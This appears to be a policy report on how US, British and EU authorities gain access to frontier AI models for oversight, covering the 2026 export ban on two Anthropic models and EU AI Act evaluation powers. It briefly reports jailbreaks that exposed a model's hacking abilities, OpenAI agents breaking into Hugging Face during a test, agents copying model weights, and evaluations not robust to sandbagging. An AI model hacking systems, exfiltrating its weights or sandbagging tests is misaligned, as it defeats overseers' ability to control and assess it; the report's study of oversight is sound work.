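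None of these promises gives the government access to a model. The administration also hasn't explained how it will monitor the promises, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. As of October, nothing made public gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

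The accord has already led OpenAI to give outsiders of its own choosing access to its systems. In November the company announced agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different points in training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord.

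On paper, these evaluators get deeper access than any public document promises the government. OpenAI evidently thinks it can show outsiders its code without unacceptable risk, at least on its own premises. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and developers can limit what such firms see or stop using them, so a government that relied on their reports would depend on access that OpenAI could withdraw.

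CAISI has become weaker. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

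The centre has still published some guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions. These include guarding against agents that copy model weights, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This guidance is for developers and doesn't disclose how any particular model performed.

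### Treating oversight as national security

RUSI calls this shift "securitisation", in which officials present a subject as an urgent threat and a small group then makes decisions that would normally be open to debate. For AI models, the shift moves access from a civilian institute towards the NSA and makes the findings harder to see.

Suppose government testers conclude that a new model can't break into hospital networks. If they publish their method, university researchers can repeat the test, and one of them may notice that the testers gave the model too little time. If the method is classified, only people with security clearance can find the mistake. Congress can ask for a classified briefing, but most of its members couldn't judge the test without technical help, and the experts they would normally call may not have clearance.

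There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. The NSA could test whether a model finds a software flaw that the agency hasn't disclosed, but publishing that test would help attackers. Secret questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, where they would inflate its score. An agency that follows foreign hackers can judge whether a model would help them do something they can't already do. The NSA also has secure buildings and staff with clearance, while CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

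In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the risks are real and that governments may have a duty to act on them. He worries that once information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they understand the danger, and outsiders can't prove otherwise because they haven't seen the evidence. He also expects subtler pressure. An official who dislikes a model can take longer to finish its evaluation instead of banning it.

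The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects mainly to the arbitrary power this gives a president. It argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because developers saw what happened to Anthropic in June. In its hypothetical examples, a president secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other, or holds back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but argues that outsiders could not tell a legitimate restriction from an abusive one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, similarly called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

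The secrecy also disadvantages the smaller developers that missed the preview Stan described. A company that knows roughly what the government looks for can prepare its model before the review starts, while a newcomer might have to delay its launch to fix a problem it could have avoided.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. An agency that tests a model's hacking skills, for example, has no particular reason to check whether the model discriminates against job applicants.

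The arguments for secrecy are much more convincing for the test questions and some findings than for the review procedure. A foreign hacker gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, who decides, what officials may do with the model afterwards, or how a developer can appeal. The European Union publishes its legal basis for evaluating models, and American officials could do the same while keeping the benchmarks secret. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further by requiring the government to disclose any restriction on a model and letting developers challenge it in court.

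### Models that are never released

The order's 30-day period comes before a release, so a developer that uses a model only inside the company may never have to offer access. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, published in July 2026, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, estimated that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, have never released a model.

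Internal models can be dangerous too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, and Leicht identifies their model as OpenAI's leading internal one. Someone who stole such a model might also have better hacking tools than the government officials trying to stop the next attack. Developers increasingly use their internal models for AI research, so a company could build several generations of them before releasing anything.

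The order lets developers ask whether models "under development" are covered. It leaves unclear whether officials could then test the model or only review the developer's results, and at what stage of development this would happen.

The America First Policy Institute proposes that a developer should disclose a model as soon as it matches or exceeds the best the company already has on the classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development. It offers three ways to do this:

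| Option | What the government would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the voluntary framework to internal models | Access as soon as a model reaches the threshold | A developer can decline |
| Require top companies to submit such models | The same access, without relying on consent | The order provides no power to compel it |
| Have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly | Benchmark scores, computing power spent on internal use, and known vulnerabilities | Officials depend on the company's own figures |

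The threshold would be hard to apply. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and each could be slightly better than the last, so a company might have to notify the government every few days. Officials could avoid this by requiring notice only after a minimum improvement. Developers would also have to run the classified tests on unfinished models, so they would need someone with clearance on site or would have to send the model elsewhere for testing.

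Monthly reports would be the easiest to introduce and the least risky, since no model would leave the company. Officials could at least use them to tell when to ask for more. The institute wrote its proposal before the agencies finished the framework. The agencies may have closed the gap since then, but nobody outside can check.

### An overseer that is also a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a developer might hesitate to give the government more access. Anthropic wanted safeguards to stop the military using its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic's attempt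 to negotiate one.

Trump said in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but RUSI doubts that this reassured developers. It argues that a company just labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access.

The NSA decides which of Anthropic's models are covered, and it belongs to the Defense Department, which punished Anthropic over the terms of a contract. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, sits on the Super Intelligence Force. CAISSI is more independent of the military, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls after learning that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. A developer that shows CAISSI a weakness has to consider who else in the Commerce Department will hear about it.

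The form of access also affects how much a developer has to fear from a customer. Suppose a military agency wants a model to help with surveillance and the developer's contract forbids it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can detect the use and close the account. If the agency holds the weights on a classified network, it can train the model to stop refusing, and the developer may never find out. The contract would still apply, but the developer would have trouble proving a breach. The agency would be tempted to use even a version supplied only for testing if it already came without refusals.

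There is no public evidence that the government has used a safety test to gain an advantage in a contract dispute. Anthropic was still letting the government test its unreleased models in June, months after the dispute began. It apparently considered that access acceptable, but it might object to handing over weights.

The government could reduce these fears by keeping inspectors separate from buyers. It could have a civilian body run the tests, bar inspectors from sharing what they learn with procurement officials, and require that any test version be deleted after the review. Leicht also wants outside evaluators to become good enough that intelligence agencies can't claim only they can do the work. The limits on "use" promised in the order could include such rules, and the unpublished framework may already contain some of them. But developers can't enforce the order in court, so they could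 rely on those limits only if they were written into a contract or a law.

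## How do export controls affect sharing with foreign overseers?

Export controls let the US Commerce Department stop an American developer from showing a model to a foreign overseer, even if the developer is willing. In June 2026 the department used them to bar all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. No court has ruled on whether it had the power to do this. By September the White House was instead informally asking developers to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

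### How does American export control work?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it sets detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

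Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it (the end user) and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a control number. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it has concerns about the end user. For instance, a company might be free to sell a program to a Belgian university but need a licence to sell the same program to a Chinese military intelligence unit. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime, as the Justice Department notes in a court filing.

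An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export, called a deemed export, to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Showing controlled code to a German engineer in California therefore counts as an export to Germany. American citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons under the rules, wherever they were born.

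BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS does not publish the letters, so a foreign regulator may not know that a developer has received one.

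### What happened to the rule on closed weights?

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most capable closed models on the export control list under the number 4E091. A developer would have had to check whether it needed a licence before sending such weights to a foreign regulator.

The rule never had much effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Lawyers disagree about its status since then. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS rescinded the rule that month. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also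 described 4E091 as unenforced.

The difference could matter to a developer planning to share weights. If the text is still in the regulations, the government could revive the control by announcing that it will enforce it. If the text has been removed, the government would need to issue a new rule or send a letter to a particular company. Either way, BIS was not enforcing the 4E091 requirement in late June 2026.

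### The ban of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The law firm HSF Kramer says it was essentially the company's restricted Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, and that Anthropic had let the government preview it. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that exposed the model's hacking abilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models.

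On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use it anywhere in the world. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

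The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said a tester had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts without endorsing either. Six weeks after the ban, it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

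On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, a list of "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An American power company on the list could therefore let a French employee use Mythos 5, but the French government still couldn't use it.

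OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 the same day, at the government's request. No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public, but after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree without one.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5. The department kept the power to restrict access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. Before the controls were lifted, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' nationality. If it can sort users by nationality, a future order might shut out only foreigners. That would disrupt Americans less and so be easier for officials to impose, but it would be just as bad for a foreign overseer.

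### What legal grounds did Commerce cite?

Commerce cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Its other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

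The second ground is a poor match for a ban on all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. An order limited to the countries listed in section 744.22 would not have applied to overseers in London or Brussels.

### Is a model a controlled item?

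Export law covers weights more easily than any other part of a model, since they are information that can be copied and sent abroad. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit. A control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them and foreign overseers who inspect them or hold a copy, but not ordinary users, who never receive them.

A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. For example, a model might explain how to build hacking software that is on the control list. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the June letter didn't rely on this theory. The letter named the two models rather than any particular answers, and it didn't identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

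In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and argue about the technical details later. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, reply that the rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", while a model produces new answers for unknown users worldwide.

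Loveless makes a good argument for allowing Commerce to control frontier models in some form, but doesn't establish that every use of a model is an export. For overseers with an API account, that is the part of the dispute that matters most.

### Is remote use an export?

BIS had previously taken the position, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, and according to Mayer Brown they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights or the architecture.

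Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by distilling its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a proven method. However, the largest campaigns that Anthropic reported took millions of exchanges. The risk of distillation could justify limiting how many answers a foreign user may collect, but it hardly makes a single query a transfer of the model.

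Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and which was still pending at the end of June, would let BIS regulate remote access to items under its rules. Critics of the June order see the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. They may be right, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt about an existing power. Even if the bill becomes law, Commerce will have to show that a model is an item under its rules before regulating access to it.

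### Legion's lawsuit ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company used Fable 5 to develop its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the federal court in Washington to strike down the order and to suspend it while the case proceeds, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access To Top-Tier Anthropic Models*. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

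Legion argued that the order went beyond every law that could authorize it, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which doesn't allow controls on "informational materials". Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims powers of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February, in a case where the doctrine was central.

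Legion LegalTech dropped its suit after Commerce lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore set no precedent for either side, and Anthropic never challenged the order in court, so Commerce could use the same theory again. When Legion sued, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, warned that the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

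Five Democratic senators raised similar questions on 3 August in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked which legal powers the administration would use in future, how a developer could contest a restriction, and how the administration would avoid cutting off users in allied countries. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

### Three cases

Mayer Brown describes a broad and a narrow reading of the June letter. On the broad reading, Commerce now treats frontier models in general as controlled technology and any foreign use of them as an export. On the narrow reading, Commerce was addressing only a few models whose answers could help someone carry out cyberattacks, and the status of other models has not changed. The table applies both readings to a model that no letter covers.

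| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sends weights to the EU's AI Office in Brussels | An export that needs a licence | An export, but it needs a licence only if Commerce has restricted that model | Settled that it is an export; uncertain whether it needs a licence |
| A European official in Brussels queries a model on American servers | An export that needs a licence | Normally not an export, but possibly one if the model can give dangerous help with hacking | Uncertain |
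| A German expert inspects weights at the developer's office in San Francisco | A deemed export to Germany that needs a licence | Probably a deemed export, but it needs a licence only if Commerce has restricted that model | Uncertain, though reading controlled source code is clearly a deemed export |

Under the letter, all three activities involving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed a licence between 12 and 30 June, assuming that the letter was lawful.

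Sending weights to Brussels is the simplest case, because a copy of the model crosses a border. If Commerce has restricted the model, the sender must apply to BIS for a licence, even though the recipient is a friendly regulator and European law requires it to keep secrets. Those facts could persuade BIS to grant the licence.

In the second case, the risk depends largely on what the official asks for. An official who uses the public product to summarise documents is doing what millions of other foreigners do, but one who tests whether a version without refusals can break into a hospital network is asking for the kind of answer that worried Commerce in June. The narrow reading therefore protects routine use better than it protects a serious safety test. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the official a score or a description of the result instead of working attack code, but the official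 would learn less.

As the third case shows, export law still applies when inspection takes place on the developer's premises, even though this greatly reduces the risk of theft. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer could argue that weights fall outside the deemed-export rule because people can't read them, which makes them more like object code. It could also limit the inspector to measurements that don't reveal the weights. Nobody has tested either approach in court.

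Whether showing controlled information to an inspector counts as a deemed export, and to which country, may depend on the inspector's citizenship and immigration status. If the German expert has an American green card, there is no deemed export. If she has no green card but later became a British citizen, the export would be to Britain. A developer may therefore ask a foreign regulator to send American citizens or permanent residents. This would avoid a deemed export, but few of the regulator's own staff could then take part. Those inspectors would still need permission to take controlled information out of the United States.

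### What happened to British access?

UK AISI had been testing Fable 5's safeguards. A few days before the ban, the head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, said the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats this from SiliconANGLE, which linked the statement to the government's decision. Most accounts attribute the decision to Amazon's report instead. If SiliconANGLE is right, a foreign overseer helped cause the ban that cut off its own access, which would give other overseers a reason to keep their findings quiet.

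The June letter applied to all foreigners, including British officials. There seems to be no public record of whether AISI obtained a licence during the 18 days. The 26 June exemption probably didn't cover AISI, since Anthropic described the exempt partners as American organisations.

AISI's access became less certain after the ban ended. In September its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and de Zoete said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

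On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models before UK access*. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg, though the British government played down its effect.

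The official's reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an American official who had told Axios much the same in June, saying that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger. So the government may want to keep a powerful hacking tool from everyone abroad until American agencies have prepared for it, and may not distrust British testers in particular.

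As far as anyone has reported, the September request was not an export-control order. A developer could legally ignore it, but the officials who made it can recommend an is-informed letter. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give more international partners access to Mythos 5.1 as soon as possible, according to *ΗΠΑ*, on the Greek news site Enikos.

### Does the secret framework limit sharing?

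Nobody outside the government and the companies it has briefed can say how export controls affect sharing with foreign overseers. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed this on 13 October among the questions that the unpublished framework leaves open.

The executive order behind the framework lets the American government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". If a foreign testing institute can be a trusted partner, the framework would delay its access but not prevent it. The September request fits that sequence. But it is unclear from the public text whether a foreign government can be a partner, and American officials help choose the partners.

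A delay could be harmless or ruin a test, depending on the developer's schedule. Suppose American testers finish with a model on 1 September and the public release is on 1 October. AISI would have a month to find problems while the developer could still fix them before release. If the developer releases the model as soon as the Americans finish, AISI gets it on the same day as everyone else. It can then warn the public about a flaw but can't prevent the release.

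### Do the controls protect more than they cost?

The best argument for the controls is that some models are dangerous in the wrong hands. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, oppose the June order but accept that a model like Mythos could help a hostile group attack banks or infrastructure if its safeguards failed. The controls also let the government act quickly, since an is-informed letter works within hours, while a new regulation takes months. Foreign overseers also tend to want the versions with the fewest safeguards, so a government has some reason to ask how well the overseers would protect them.

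Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls don't work for long. They point out that China narrowed the gap in AI during three years of American restrictions on chips. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, so this doesn't show that they failed. Moonshot, for example, expects to release major models much less often if it loses its overseas computing power.

They also say that a ban on foreigners shuts out most of American laboratories' engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, and the ban doesn't apply to them.

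The main problem for foreign overseers is that export controls give developers a lawful reason to refuse their requests. A developer may face a fine in Europe for withholding its weights and prosecution in the United States for handing them over, so it may be telling the truth when it says it can't cooperate. But the regulator can't easily check, because is-informed letters, which notify a company that it needs an export license, are confidential.

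The regulator could ask the developer to apply for an export licence and report the result. A developer that wants to cooperate has little reason to refuse, so one that never applies probably finds the restriction convenient. Asking the developer to apply works only if BIS answers in reasonable time. If the answer takes six months, the regulator may receive information about a model that customers no longer use.

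Allies may also turn to other suppliers. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These models must have been in development before the ban, so the launches show how rivals used the ban in their marketing, but not how many customers switched. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that could gain customers from the ban, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

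Overseers can't switch between models as freely as customers can. If people in Britain use Claude, British testers need to examine Claude, and access to a Chinese model doesn't meet that need. The longer-term risk for the United States is that customers abroad will move to models that no American agency reviews.

Rasser proposes that allied governments recognise each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten members of an existing international network of testing bodies. An ally could then rely on an American evaluation without seeing the model. But it would have to trust that evaluation, which is hard when the American testing centre has stopped publishing its results.

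Commerce could also exempt particular overseers. Its second letter to Anthropic already used a list of approved organisations and covered their foreign employees. A similar list could include UK AISI or the EU's AI Office, for named models and under agreed security conditions. An exemption would remove the legal obstacle, but each overseer would still need an agreement with the developer or a law in its own jurisdiction requiring access.

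## What can the European Union demand, and what has it obtained?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to a frontier model, including its weights and source code, and fine a developer that refuses. As far as the public knows, by December 2026 the Commission had only asked companies for information. Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI did the same with its latest models, but that agency doesn't enforce the AI Act.

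### What must the AI Office show before it demands access?

The AI Office can begin by requesting information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The developer must reply with documents and explanations showing that it meets its duties. For the most advanced models, those duties include dealing with "systemic risks", such as chemical and biological incidents, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

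The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the Commission to require this dialogue before any demand for access, but the final rules leave it optional.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 only for two purposes. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of the most advanced models, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the board's consent.

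For a frontier model, the systemic-risk ground is fairly easy to meet. The AI Office doesn't have to suspect a breach, and Article 92 doesn't require it to try an information request first. It could go straight to an evaluation to look for a hidden backdoor in a leading model, for example. But to check only whether a developer had an adequate copyright policy, it would have to ask for documents first, and it would struggle to justify seeing the weights even if the answers were poor.

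CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of the trade association that proposed the USMCA annex on weights, argued that access should be a last resort. That is a fair description of the rule for compliance checks, but the Act does not require the authorities to try other measures first when they investigate systemic risks. Article 78(2) gives CCIA Europe a better argument, because it limits the authorities to data strictly necessary for their work.

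In its request, the AI Office must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn of possible fines. Article 101 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) caps a fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Article 78(2) also requires the authorities to protect what they receive with adequate and effective cybersecurity, and to delete it when they no longer need it. The duty to delete would cover a copy of the weights. The article doesn't set a measurable security standard comparable to RAND's security levels, so a developer can't tell from the law whether the AI Office's computers would keep out a state's hackers.

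### How deep can the access go?

The Act mentions only access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July, also lists internal access, weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. Such modification could include editing a model's reasoning partway through a test, as Apollo Research did with o3.

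The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. If a company's researchers can read a model's activations, the Commission can ask to do the same. It could also request a kind of access that no employee has, because the wording is "may include but is not limited to".

The Commission must make each request through a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds, which prevents a developer from granting access too slow to be useful. A test of one million queries would take more than 69 days at ten queries a minute, but less than 17 hours at 1,000 a minute. The developer must also not leave in place technical "or other constraints" that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

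The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Together with Article 78(2), this would probably oblige the Commission to explain why it needed a copy of the weights when it could inspect them on the developer's machines. It might have a good reason if it suspected the developer of interfering with the tests.

Another provision lets the Commission require a developer to disable logs of the Commission's access, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. He argued that a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA replied that without logs a developer can't verify that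 those given access used it only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe pointed out that the Act itself requires developers to keep their most advanced models secure.

The security objection grows stronger with deeper access. A log of the evaluators' questions would help a developer game the evaluation, but a record of how much data leaves the servers reveals much less about the questions and may be the only way to notice a theft. The Commission could tell the developer to stop recording the questions but keep measuring the outgoing data. BSA's proposal for a jointly agreed logging protocol would allow this.

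### What must appointed experts promise?

Outside experts who carry out an evaluation for the Commission must declare their interests, stay independent throughout their appointment and maintain suitable security. They also have the duties in Article 78(2) and the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials. The Commission can choose them from a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

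A developer may submit reasoned observations about an expert, for example about ties to a competitor. The Commission may end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The rules are weakest on the jobs experts take after inspecting a model. Uuk proposed barring experts from working for any developer of general-purpose models for 12 months after their appointment, partly so that they wouldn't write favourable reports in the hope of a job. The Commission didn't adopt this. It is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom an accused developer hires to read confidential case files. Unlike the people who inspect the model, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it.

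### What did companies object to, and what changed?

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft's terms. The Commission later changed the draft in several places.

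| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | A list that included weights and source code, without a test of need | Much the same list, but access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employee-level access | Named as one form of access | Still named, with wording that shows it isn't the limit |
| Logs of the Commission's access | The developer may have to "disable and remove" them | The developer may have to disable them |
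| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Developer's objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | No duty to declare them | A compulsory declaration |

Companies got better procedures but failed to remove the access they disliked most. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases. BSA wanted the Commission to delete weights, source code and employee-level access from the list.

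BSA argued that overseers otherwise expect developers to guard their weights strictly, and that demanding access contradicts that duty. It also warned that less trustworthy governments could cite the European precedent. BSA claimed that the Commission could learn all it needs through monitored API access, joint testing or "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody". Such an environment can give inspectors white-box access to the weights without giving them a copy, and the regulation allows for it, so BSA's argument is mainly against the Commission taking custody of the weights.

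BSA's claim that access to source code adds no value is weaker, because an overseer may need the code to check that the safeguards run on every request. The Act also names source code explicitly, so the Commission would have kept the power to demand the code even if it had removed the words "source code" from the regulation.

Uuk defended the list by citing METR's evaluators, who noted that their test of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". He also wanted the regulation to give the Commission versions of a model without safeguards and to require the Commission to publish summaries of its findings. The final text has neither provision, though a request for access to "all the elements" necessary for an evaluation could probably cover a version without safeguards.

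BSA raised a practical problem that the final text doesn't resolve. Developers often run their models on another company's cloud and may have no right to let inspectors in. The original developer of an open-weight model may not host it at all, while thousands of others do. An access decision would have to specify whose machines it covers, and the Commission might also need the cloud company's cooperation.

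### How did the EU get access to Mythos?

The EU's most public attempt to get access to a frontier model took place outside this procedure. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched a programme that gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to find and fix software flaws. UK AISI was the only one of them outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The Commission had to ask Anthropic for access because it couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on such models.

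On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which had offered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative. CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing possible access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that Regnier avoided a question about whether the Commission had requested Anthropic's Mythos.

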